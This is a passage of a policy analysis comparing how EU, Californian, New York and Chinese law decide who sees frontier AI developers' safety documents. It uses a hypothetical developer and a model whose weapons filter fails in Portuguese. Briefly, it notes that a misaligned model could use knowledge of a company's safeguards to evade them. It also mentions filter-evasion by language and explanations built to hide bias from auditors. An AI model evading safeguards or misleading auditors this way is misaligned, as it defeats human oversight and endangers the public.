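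Amendments to New York's AI safety law replaced almost all of the original text. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It would also have made developers keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes neither provision.

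New York's amended RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and a transparency report. They may redact both for the same reasons as under SB 53, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and reports identical. The one difference in wording is that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each matter, which may give officials a basis for rejecting a vague one.

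In New York, the confidential filings go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They also send summaries of risks from internal use every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the incident reports and the summaries with other government bodies.

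New York exempts these filings from its Freedom of Information Law. For the internal-use reports, however, the exemption cites section 1421 of the act, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that these reports are therefore not exempt, but a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant to exempt them.

New York's office must produce an annual report from 2028, a year after California's first. Besides anonymised information about incidents, the report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company and its main owners, and a large developer that has not filed one may not operate a frontier model in the state.

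Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for failing to publish or report, and these are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the limits before the amendment were $10 million and $30 million. The act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation, so a researcher who thought Norvane had redacted too much could only complain.

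New York's most important addition may be its new office's power to make further rules. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send it the safety frameworks. It might well be able to require full risk assessments too, without new legislation. California's office has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### Whether federal law has displaced either act

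Both acts are still law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and members of Congress have proposed overriding state AI laws. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

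President Trump has also tried to limit state regulation. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

Federal contracts could still reduce what California receives or what the public reads. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If Norvane supplied Tarn to the military under a contract that barred the company from discussing weapons tests, Norvane could argue that it no longer had to publish a summary of them.

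California and New York may accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. New York requires developers who use this option to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California has no such requirement, so a developer could comply by reporting only to the federal government.

### China's filing system

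China started with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos or news stories people see. Since March 2022, companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of these algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under Article 24 of the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a company must submit its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public within ten working days of launch.

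The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, extended the system to chatbots and similar products. A provider that offers the public in mainland China a service with this kind of influence must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, the assessment has become a separate, more demanding filing that companies complete before launch. They apply to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which examines the papers and tests the service before the national body decides.

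The application for a generative service includes a security assessment, the company's user agreement, the rules its workers followed when labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. During later inspections, officials can also ask the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. The officials must keep trade secrets, state secrets and personal information confidential.

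*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, required a provider to have at least 2,000 questions for testing the content that its model generates, and a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 questions from the second set. A national standard, also public, replaced this document in November 2025. Outsiders can therefore learn what a model has to achieve in China, but not how well any particular model did. Tarn would pass the refusal test if it refused 95% of the sampled questions, but since the questions would be mostly in Chinese, officials might never discover its weakness in Portuguese.

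The 2024 standard called for providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but these weapons were not among the 31 specific risks that the test questions had to cover. Those risks mainly concerned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A company could therefore complete the required tests without writing a serious assessment of biological risk.

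The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes separate lists for algorithms and for generative services. Its first list of algorithms, in August 2022, had 30 entries. Each entry gives the algorithm's name, type, company, product, main purpose and filing number. Readers can also look up the company's own short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The self-assessment report remains confidential.

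Entries for generative services contain even less. The administration began publishing this list in April 2024, and it contained 302 services by the end of that year. Each entry gives the model's name, the company, the province and the date, usually with a filing number that the company must also display to users. From Tarn's one-line entry, a reader could confirm that Norvane had completed the process, but could not see any test results, the changes officials had asked for or the remaining risks. The list also omits failed applications, so nobody can use it to work out how strict the review is.

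Researchers can still request the underlying documents from public bodies under China's *Regulations on Open Government Information*, and can appeal against a refusal and go to court. But the regulations forbid the release of state secrets and of information that could endanger national security, public security or social stability. Officials must also withhold trade secrets unless the company consents or the officials decide that secrecy would seriously harm the public interest. Because these grounds are so broad, a request for a security assessment of a leading model has little chance of success.

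China also has no counterpart to the American states' rules on internal use. The generative AI measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The measures therefore do not entitle the regulator to documentation on an internal model, even one far more capable than a public chatbot for which it may receive extensive documentation.

### One risk assessment under four sets of rules

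Suppose Norvane has written an assessment of whether Tarn could help someone make a biological weapon, and is about to release the model to the public in all four places. Suppose also that Tarn counts as a model with systemic risk in the EU and that Norvane has signed the EU's Code of Practice. China does not clearly require such an assessment, but suppose Norvane has included it in its filing there. The table leaves out Norvane's staff and contractors, who see whatever the company shows them.

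| | Who sees the full text | Who sees a summary or redacted version | Who sees nothing | Who can challenge the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, through the Model Report or a formal request, and any experts the Commission appoints | The public, but only where the Code requires Norvane to publish a summary | Researchers, customers and the public, if there is no published summary | The Commission can reject Norvane's secrecy claims in an enforcement case. EU citizens and residents can request the document and sue, but the Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. |
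| California | Nobody automatically. The Attorney General can try to obtain it by subpoena. | Everyone, through the transparency report | Nobody, since Norvane must publish a summary. If the assessment concerned only internal use, the Office of Emergency Services would get a confidential summary and the public would get nothing. | The Attorney General can sue if Norvane's published report or redactions break the law. Private individuals cannot seek the act's penalties, and confidential filings are exempt from records requests. |
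| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody automatically. The Attorney General could seek it in an investigation, and the new office might require it under future rules. | Everyone, through the transparency report | Nobody, since Norvane must publish a summary. If the assessment concerned only internal use, the new office would get a confidential summary and the public would get nothing. | The Attorney General can sue, as in California. The act gives private individuals no right to sue, and confidential filings are exempt from records requests. |
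| China | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial office | Nobody | Researchers, customers and the public, who see only the entry in the list | People can request the document, appeal and sue, but officials can refuse on broad grounds of security, social stability and trade secrecy. |

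## The case for showing the documents to authorities alone

Supporters of authority-only access think that the people who can act on a danger should see everything and that nobody else needs the detail. Few of them have set out the whole case in one place. Companies and trade groups made parts of it while lobbying over California's SB 53, and researchers who want governments to control dangerous AI research have made other parts.

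### Secrecy by default and secrecy for listed hazards

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed an early version of SB 53, warning that publishing a developer's detailed safety protocol risked "creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote in a joint letter, quoted in the California State Assembly analysis, that it would be better not to require disclosure of trade secrets or cybersecurity information at all than to make developers justify redactions.

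These groups favoured secrecy by default, and they wanted less disclosure to anyone, including the authorities. The Chamber and its allies complained about having to send the state confidential summaries every quarter, and the Business Software Alliance preferred companies' internal assessments to outside audits. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the industry raised concerns about trade secrets mostly in the office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rather than in public.

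OpenAI came closer to the authority-only view in August 2025. Its letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. A company with such an agreement might then not have had to publish a report for Californians.

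OpenAI has since changed its position. In June 2026 it released a plan for federal law, which Khan (2026) reproduces and annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan would have developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In August 2026 OpenAI also asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during their development (Fortune, 2026).

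The June plan allows secrecy only for listed hazards. Companies publish by default and need a reason for each exception. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters (2025), Wiener defended SB 53 in similar terms, pointing to its provisions for redaction and confidential reports. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also want summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties.

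The two positions differ most over documents that nobody has a strong reason to hide. Norvane's procedure for approving a release, for example, would stay unpublished under secrecy by default, even if publishing it would do no harm.

### Attackers and rivals

An attacker who read Norvane's test results would learn to write in Portuguese. The argument from attack has three premises: some documents make a model easier to misuse, developers need time to fix the weaknesses these documents reveal, and nobody can recall a document after publication. The conclusion is that such documents should go only to an authority, which can order a fix without alerting attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use details of a company's safeguards to evade them.

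*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened, rejects a broad version of this argument. The report argues that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, and that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. But it also recommends care with specific vulnerabilities, and advance notice to the people who can fix them. The argument is therefore convincing for withholding a specific weakness that Norvane has not yet fixed, but much less convincing for withholding the general fact that filters can fail in some languages.

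Publication could also let rivals copy a company's methods. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a pricing model, which a competitor could replicate to benefit from the company's data and commercial strategy at a fraction of the cost. If publication gives methods away and an authority has no product to sell, companies should show their methods only to the authority. Charnock and colleagues note that even the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy. Evidence of a large increase in that share might also push competitors to automate their own research faster.

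The argument concerns safety as well as commercial interests. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse. If Norvane published an efficient training method, careless developers and hostile states could use it too, and no later law could remove that knowledge.

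Both arguments depend on the authority being able to keep its files safe. The California experts thought companies could give governments sensitive commercial information "at little risk", but only if the government had good information security. An office that held every leading developer's training methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### Candour and unspoiled tests

A law that makes Norvane hand over a document can't easily make its engineers write their doubts in it. If they expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read a test report, they may leave out the Portuguese results or never run the test. Candor is less risky for them if the only outside readers are officials who must keep the report secret. If this is right, the regulator gets a fuller record under confidentiality than anyone would get under publication.

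EU data protection officials owe companies confidentiality, even after leaving office, and in return companies must be forthright or face sanctions. Some AI companies offer voluntary versions of this bargain. Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company aims to tell governments about a model that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, possibly including test results and plans to reduce the risk, if they can keep the information confidential. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, scored this part at 50%, partly because "may" and "aim to" committed the company to so little, so confidentiality alone evidently did not produce a firm promise.

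The argument from candour is also stronger for some authorities than for others. Norvane might speak more freely to a testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute than to the European Commission, because only the Commission can fine it.

Tests also need secrecy because developers can train their models for questions they know. This can happen by accident, since the web text used for training may include published questions. Testers should therefore keep the questions to themselves or share them only with an authority.

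This argument applies to the questions and perhaps the scoring key, but to very little else. Norvane's engineers could not learn from the 68% figure which requests got through a regulator's test. China already publishes its pass mark while keeping the questions confidential.

### Public powers and private property

Lehane argued that national bodies can carry out reviews that a US state "simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI's 2026 plan lists the federal government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers as things no company can replicate. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a Portuguese-speaking group is trying to buy a dangerous pathogen. An official with the right clearance would know that the weakness in Tarn's filter was urgent, while a university researcher would know only that the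 filter was poor.

A government official who reads the documents can demand more records and, in some countries, order a fix. The official can also be punished for leaking the documents. Few other readers have the knowledge to understand them, the power to act on them and a legal duty to keep them secret. Companies have already trusted governments with material they would not publish. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety classifiers, then used the faults the testers found to strengthen the classifiers.

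Khan agrees that the government's assets are real, but adds that using them to evaluate models would take clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. The argument also gives a reason for authorities to read the documents but no reason to exclude researchers, since a researcher can read the same file without making it less useful to an official. Supporters need one of the other arguments to justify limiting access to authorities.

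The last argument is that if a trade secret is property and publication destroys its value, a government that forces publication takes something from the owner. The government should therefore read the secret in confidence or pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides. The Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It rejected the claim for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then Monsanto knew the agency could disclose it.

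Giving companies advance notice may not always protect a disclosure law from a trade secret challenge. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although the companies knew about the law before they had to comply. The trade secret argument against publication is weaker in the EU, because the trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

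Norvane would have a good claim if a regulator promised to keep its training recipe secret and then published it. It would have a weaker claim against a law that made disclosure a condition of selling future models, and probably no claim over information that was never a trade secret.

### Which documents the arguments cover

The table applies the arguments to six of Norvane's documents. It omits the argument from public powers, which applies to all of them equally.

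| Document | Helps attackers | Helps rivals | Publication discourages candour | Publication spoils a test | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test results by language | Yes, until Norvane fixes the filter | Little | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Exact test requests | Yes | Little | Little | Yes | Possibly |
| Training methods | Little | Yes | Little | No | Yes |
| Incident report | Yes, until Norvane fixes the fault | Little | Yes | No | Rarely |
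| Account of how staff use unreleased models | In parts | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
| Procedure for approving a release | No | Little | Little | No | Unlikely |

The case for withholding the weapons test results is strong while the filter remains weak, but the case for withholding the approval procedure is very poor. If the procedure requires two senior managers to approve a release after hearing from the safety team, an attacker would learn nothing useful from it. The public might be safer if a rival copied it. Norvane could remove any sensitive details, such as the activity that triggers an alert to its security staff.

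The Business Software Alliance's "roadmap" objection to publication covered the whole protocol, which would have described tests, cybersecurity and what the company would do if a model became dangerous. The objection is reasonable for some of that material, but it doesn't justify keeping the rest from the public.

### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

Physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear research in 1940, before any law required it, according to a history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Leo Szilard may have been the first. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. Germany's nuclear programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result.

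The US Congress made such secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it revised in 1954. The act restricts data about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and about making nuclear material and using it to produce energy. The law treats this information as "born secret", which means it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if a student works it out from public sources. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, by contrast, officials review patent applications and can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publication would endanger national security. An order normally lasts a year, though officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation.

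In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites both acts as precedents for making researchers submit AI results to officials before publication. The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI documents. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating restricted data. If Norvane tested whether Tarn would give such instructions and kept the answers, publishing them could be a crime. A law requiring full publication would need an exception for such material, like the one in SB 53.

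The comparison with nuclear law supports much less secrecy than authority-only access would impose. The Atomic Energy Act restricts a short list of subjects. An AI developer's technical file might contain weapons tests, but also accuracy figures, energy use and the names of datasets. A law modelled on the Act would restrict only the weapons tests.

The US government has also rarely used the act to classify information that private companies produced. The Federation of American Scientists once said there had been only one case, then corrected itself after officials recalled others. One involved a laser technique for separating isotopes, and another may have involved fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s.

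Congress also came to see drawbacks in nuclear secrecy. The 1954 revision encouraged a "free interchange of ideas and criticism" for the sake of science, industry and public understanding. According to Mark and Scher, it also made declassification easier by making the test whether release would create an "undue risk", rather than merely whether it would harm national defence.

Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, but no equally strong physical barrier limits the use of a stolen AI method. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. A leaked AI method could therefore spread faster than a leaked bomb design, which is a reason to guard it more carefully. But other researchers can also discover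 it more easily, and Scher warns that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

Even nuclear secrecy failed in a well-known case. In 1979 Howard Morland used public information and interviews to explain the hydrogen bomb in an article for *The Progressive*. The government persuaded a judge to block publication, arguing that the danger lay in combining certain ideas for the first time. It dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct such secrets.

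Mark and Scher find that no US agency currently has the authority to classify AI research. Courts would also presume that a ban on publication was unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. These obstacles matter less for authority-only access, because Norvane does not want to publish its training methods and legislators only have to avoid requiring it to. They would matter again if the law also barred an academic who had discovered the same method independently from publishing it.

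Patent secrecy orders may be the better model. An official has to identify the danger in a particular invention and reconsider the order each year. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sets no date after which a confidential document becomes public. If an authority had to justify withholding each of Norvane's documents every year, the Portuguese results would probably stay secret until Norvane had fixed the filter, and the approval procedure would be public from the start.

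### Does secrecy just spare companies embarrassment?

Some of the secrecy surely protects companies' reputations. Norvane would prefer that nobody read the 68% figure, whatever the risk from attackers. Supporters of authority-only access can reply that Norvane still has to explain the figure to officials who may be able to punish the company. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that, for models used internally, publishing only a summary can limit damage to a company's reputation, but a regulator may still find its practices worrying.

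A better reply is that publicity often embarrasses the wrong company. Norvane looks bad because it tested Tarn in Portuguese. A competitor that tested only in English would have no such figure to publish, even if its filter were worse. If customers and newspapers punish the company that ran the test, other companies will avoid running it. An official who read both files would notice the missing test and could ask the competitor to run it.

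This reply is persuasive only if officials receive and read the files, which neither EU nor Californian law guarantees for every document. Khan also warns that the grounds for redaction in OpenAI's plan are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan suggests that developers file the unredacted report with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

The reply also cannot justify keeping the figure secret forever. Once Norvane has fixed the filter and its competitors have run the same test, publishing the figure would no longer help attackers or single out the company that tested first.

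## The case for public disclosure and independent scrutiny

Supporters of public disclosure think a company's account of its own product can go largely unchallenged even when an authority has the full documentation. Officials may be too busy to read it, may not see what is wrong with it, or may prefer not to make trouble for the company. If anyone can read the documents, other people can catch what officials miss. Most supporters accept redacting details that pose real hazards, but want the rest published.

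### Seeing a document and hearing about it

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) criticised the draft AI Act and distinguished two things that people call transparency. Under the "logic of disclosure", outsiders see original material, such as minutes, datasets or source code. Under the "logic of communication", whoever holds the material describes it and chooses what to include. Norvane's statement that its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests is communication. A log of all 1,000 test requests would be disclosure, and would let a reader sort the requests by language.

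Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. When pressed to be more open, the bank resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it. In their view, this let the bank set the terms of its own scrutiny.

Busuioc and colleagues found the same approach in the draft Act. A provider could meet its duty to customers with instructions and statistics, without revealing how the system worked. The public would get a database entry written by the provider. Supervising authorities could ask for training data and sometimes source code, but they would mostly depend on the provider's reports. Article 70 of the draft, which became Article 78, would make it hard for them to share what they learned with parliaments, journalists or campaign groups.

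Some companies offer a second, simpler model that explains the first one's decisions. The article cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. It also cites research showing that developers could design explanations that hide a model's biases from auditors.

The adopted Act addresses part of this criticism. The draft gave people harmed by a system no way to complain to the authorities. Article 85 of the final text lets anyone complain, but complainants still cannot read the technical documentation.

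The distinction complicates the case for publishing technical documentation, because the developer writes the documentation too. If Norvane published its risk assessment, outsiders could check its reasoning but would still rely on its description of the tests. The argument is therefore strongest for raw records such as test logs. Busuioc and colleagues also want public access only in some cases, though they want independent authorities to see inside these systems in every case. They are most insistent about systems that public bodies use to make decisions about citizens, and it is harder to make the same case for a private company's chatbot.

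### Who gets to know about frontier models

A regulator acts on the public's behalf, so the public needs to be able to judge its decisions. Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, argue that democratic control is possible only if people can read the documents that public agencies hold. If the AI Office lets Tarn stay on the market, voters cannot tell whether the decision was reasonable unless they know what the office read. Spina Alì and Yu call the draft Act's choice to let only public authorities see the documentation "lamentable", because it overlooks how researchers and civil society help find flaws.

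Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about frontier models in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little about frontier research to debate laws on it. They warned that only the companies and perhaps a few senior officials might know about systems powerful enough to change the world, an imbalance of power they considered incompatible with republican government.

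They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in one of its models, but not how it had achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, with redactions for sensitive intellectual property. Regulators would not have to approve them, but scientists and the public could comment.
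- Employees who reported serious risks or breaches of the law would have legal protection.

The first measure avoids much of the harm that critics of publication fear. Rivals would learn that something was possible, which might encourage them, but they would not learn how to do it.

Kokotajlo has since gone further in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used to oppose openness about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, because he feared that publicity would speed up the race to build it. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

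Kokotajlo predicts that, by default, a few dozen people will check whether an advanced AI system is safe, and that only company leaders and selected officials will read their reports. He expects the White House to hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. He also expects the few officials involved to want secrecy as much as the company does, whereas people who defend giving access only to authorities usually have a competent regulator in mind.

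California's SB 53 has moved in the direction he fears. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use internally, and substituted the confidential summaries described earlier.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models once the scores reach a set level. At least ten thousand outside researchers could use the models under monitoring, and employees could criticise the company's safety case in public without asking permission. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists, and he concedes that some bad actors would learn some things sooner.

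In July 2026 he and his colleagues released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long policy scenario. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a related comparison of the options, currently recommends "total research transparency", under which companies could not keep their training methods secret. Outsiders could then discuss safety cases with very good information. If developers redacted their research, the quality of that discussion would depend on what they removed. According to Lawfare, the United States and China both adopt this openness in the scenario to stop racing each other. Without such an agreement, the objection that hostile states would copy efficient training methods still applies.

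Ball's later proposals are more limited. One, a draft federal statute, would apply transparency duties only to the largest developers and treats differing state rules as a burden on commerce.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for openness that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Even a developer, Anthropic, has proposed a law requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and system cards, partly to give policymakers evidence on whether they need to regulate further (*The need for transparency in frontier AI*). But companies write both kinds of document for outside readers, so Busuioc and colleagues would probably class them as communication.

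### What ten more readers add

Kokotajlo expects openness to bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to safety cases and the search for misalignment. He does not show how he reached this range. The value of extra readers also depends heavily on what they notice.

Suppose the AI Office has a 60% chance of finding a given fault from Norvane's file. Norvane then publishes the file, and ten outsiders read it, each with only a 5% chance of finding the fault. If everyone searches independently, the chance that the fault goes unnoticed falls from 40% to about 24% (0.4 × 0.95^10).

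The table shows what happens if the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|
| Only the AI Office reads the file | 0.60 |
| Ten outsiders also read it, and everyone searches independently | 0.76 |
| Only two of the ten outsiders bother to read it | 0.64 |
| All ten read it, but 30% of faults leave no trace in the file | 0.65 |
| All ten read it, and each has a 0.10 chance of finding a fault that the office misses | 0.86 |

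In the fourth case, the office still finds 60% of all faults and each outsider still finds 5%, but only 70% of faults are visible to any of them. Their findings overlap more, so the outsiders add less, and even a thousand more readers could not raise the total above 70%. A fault could be hidden from every reader if, for example, Norvane had never tested Tarn in Portuguese and the file did not list the languages it had tested. If outsiders found only faults that the office would have found anyway, they would add nothing.

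The last case supports publication most strongly. Officials who work in English might skim results for other languages, while a Brazilian researcher would turn to them first. Ten people with different knowledge can therefore be more useful than a hundred who think like the office's own staff.

### Fire alarms

Outsiders can also tell a busy authority where to look. The idea comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which studied how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Congress can inspect the agencies itself ("police patrols") or rely on complaints from people outside the government ("fire alarms"). According to *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021), the 1984 article argued that fire alarms were more efficient. An agency may also behave better from the start if it expects outsiders to report problems.

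In AI oversight, the authority plays the role of Congress and the developer plays the role of the agency. Busuioc and colleagues thought the draft AI Act gave outsiders too few ways to raise an alarm. They expected authorities to be short of staff and expertise, and to learn of problems mostly from providers' reports of their own incidents. A provider could therefore avoid the authority's attention by not reporting.

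But people who raise alarms have interests of their own. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) compares three ways for an overseer to learn what is going on. The overseer can monitor directly, which takes a lot of time. It can ask the body it supervises, which knows the facts but may not want to reveal them. Or it can rely on a third party, which saves effort but may mislead it for private reasons, so the overseer has to understand the third party's motives. Norvane's competitors, for instance, would have a reason to exaggerate the weakness in Tarn's filter.

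Cameron and Gordon describe two further problems. First, students complain about marks that are too low but never about marks that are too high. Similarly, Tarn's users will report a filter that blocks a harmless question, but someone who gets dangerous help will not report it. Second, people who raise too many alarms over small matters may be ignored when they raise an important one. False alarms also take up officials' time. If checking them cut the AI Office's own chance of finding the fault from 0.6 to 0.5, the total chance of finding it in the independent case would fall from 0.76 to about 0.70, which is still higher than the 0.6 for the office working alone.

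Warnings work best when the recipient can check them easily. If a researcher points to a line in Norvane's published results, the AI Office can verify it in minutes, while a screenshot could be a fluke or a fake. An office that already held the results could check the screenshot against them, but publication would still show outsiders where to look and let them see whether the office acted on a warning.

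### Who watches the authority

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The usual explanation, summarised in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* (Elhauge, 1991), is that a small group with a lot at stake organises easily, while members of a large group, each with little at stake, tend to leave the work to one another. Murphy (2012) adds that companies whose profits are at risk will pay for lawyers, scientists and lobbyists, and that public interest groups often lack the money to match them. Norvane could send experts to every meeting with the AI Office, but the possible victims of a weapon made with Tarn's help won't send anyone, because they don't know who they are.

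Secrecy makes this imbalance worse because the company is then the only outsider that knows what the regulator knows. If officials read the 68% figure and accept it to please Norvane, they can expect nobody else to find out. Publication would make that decision riskier for them.

It would not remove the imbalance, though. Murphy warns that procedures meant to help public interest groups can favour industry, which has more resources to use them. If Norvane published a 300-page safety case and invited comments, the most detailed ones might come from other developers who wanted the same lenient treatment.

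Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less open than federal ones and that fewer watchdog groups and reporters follow them. Confidential AI filings in California and New York go to state agencies. Publishing the filings would fix the lack of openness, but outsiders would still have to examine them.

Honest officials also make mistakes, which outside review can expose. Spina Alì and Yu point to medicines, where independent reviews have led to the withdrawal or relabelling of drugs that regulators had approved, sometimes because the regulator had made a mistake and sometimes because the manufacturer had acted in bad faith. Without such review, a regulator that had misread a file would have little reason to reopen it.

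A legislature faces the same difficulty. Lupia and McCubbins argue that delegating power to officials amounts to giving it up if the officials know so much more than legislators that legislators can't tell good decisions from bad ones. A parliament could not sensibly punish or praise the AI Office for its handling of Tarn without knowing what was in the file. But this argument does not require publication, since a parliamentary committee could read the file in confidence.

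### Evidence for people who are harmed

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and officials wrongly accused families of fraud. Some went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. According to Busuioc and colleagues, people who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

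Disclosure to the authorities alone might not have helped these families, because the authority itself was harming them. Officials may also have had little documentation to read. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries which outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about quality to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues therefore want public bodies to tell the people affected how their systems work, and to buy only from companies that agree to give up secrecy.

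In the private sector, a woman rejected by a hiring tool built on Tarn would have a reason to sue if she could read in the tool's technical file that it wrongly rejected women twice as often as men. If the file were not public, a court might order the company to hand it over, but only after she had found enough other evidence to bring a case.

Spina Alì and Yu note that the whistleblower exception in EU trade secrets law covers misconduct, wrongdoing and illegal activity, so it might not protect an employee who revealed an honest mistake in an AI system's design.

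Documents like these can show a pattern but can't prove that the tool treated a particular applicant unfairly. To prove that, she would also need the records of her own application, which the company should give to her and not to the public.

### Can outsiders understand the documents?

Most people would get very little from a safety case or a table of training settings. Busuioc and colleagues quote a critic of disclosure who compares finding the relevant part of a disclosed system to finding a needle in a haystack.

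Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, academics, lawyers and campaign groups can read the documentation for ordinary citizens, explain what they find and challenge other people's explanations. These groups already investigate secret systems by reconstructing from the outside how they work, but this takes much more effort and can leave the main question unanswered. Years after journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, researchers without access to the model still could not settle whether the journalists were right.

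This reply is convincing for documents that specialists can check. A careful reader at METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and others could do similar work if they had the material. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours public disclosure for this reason. If companies publish data on how far they have automated their own research, outside experts can model the trend and publish their results.

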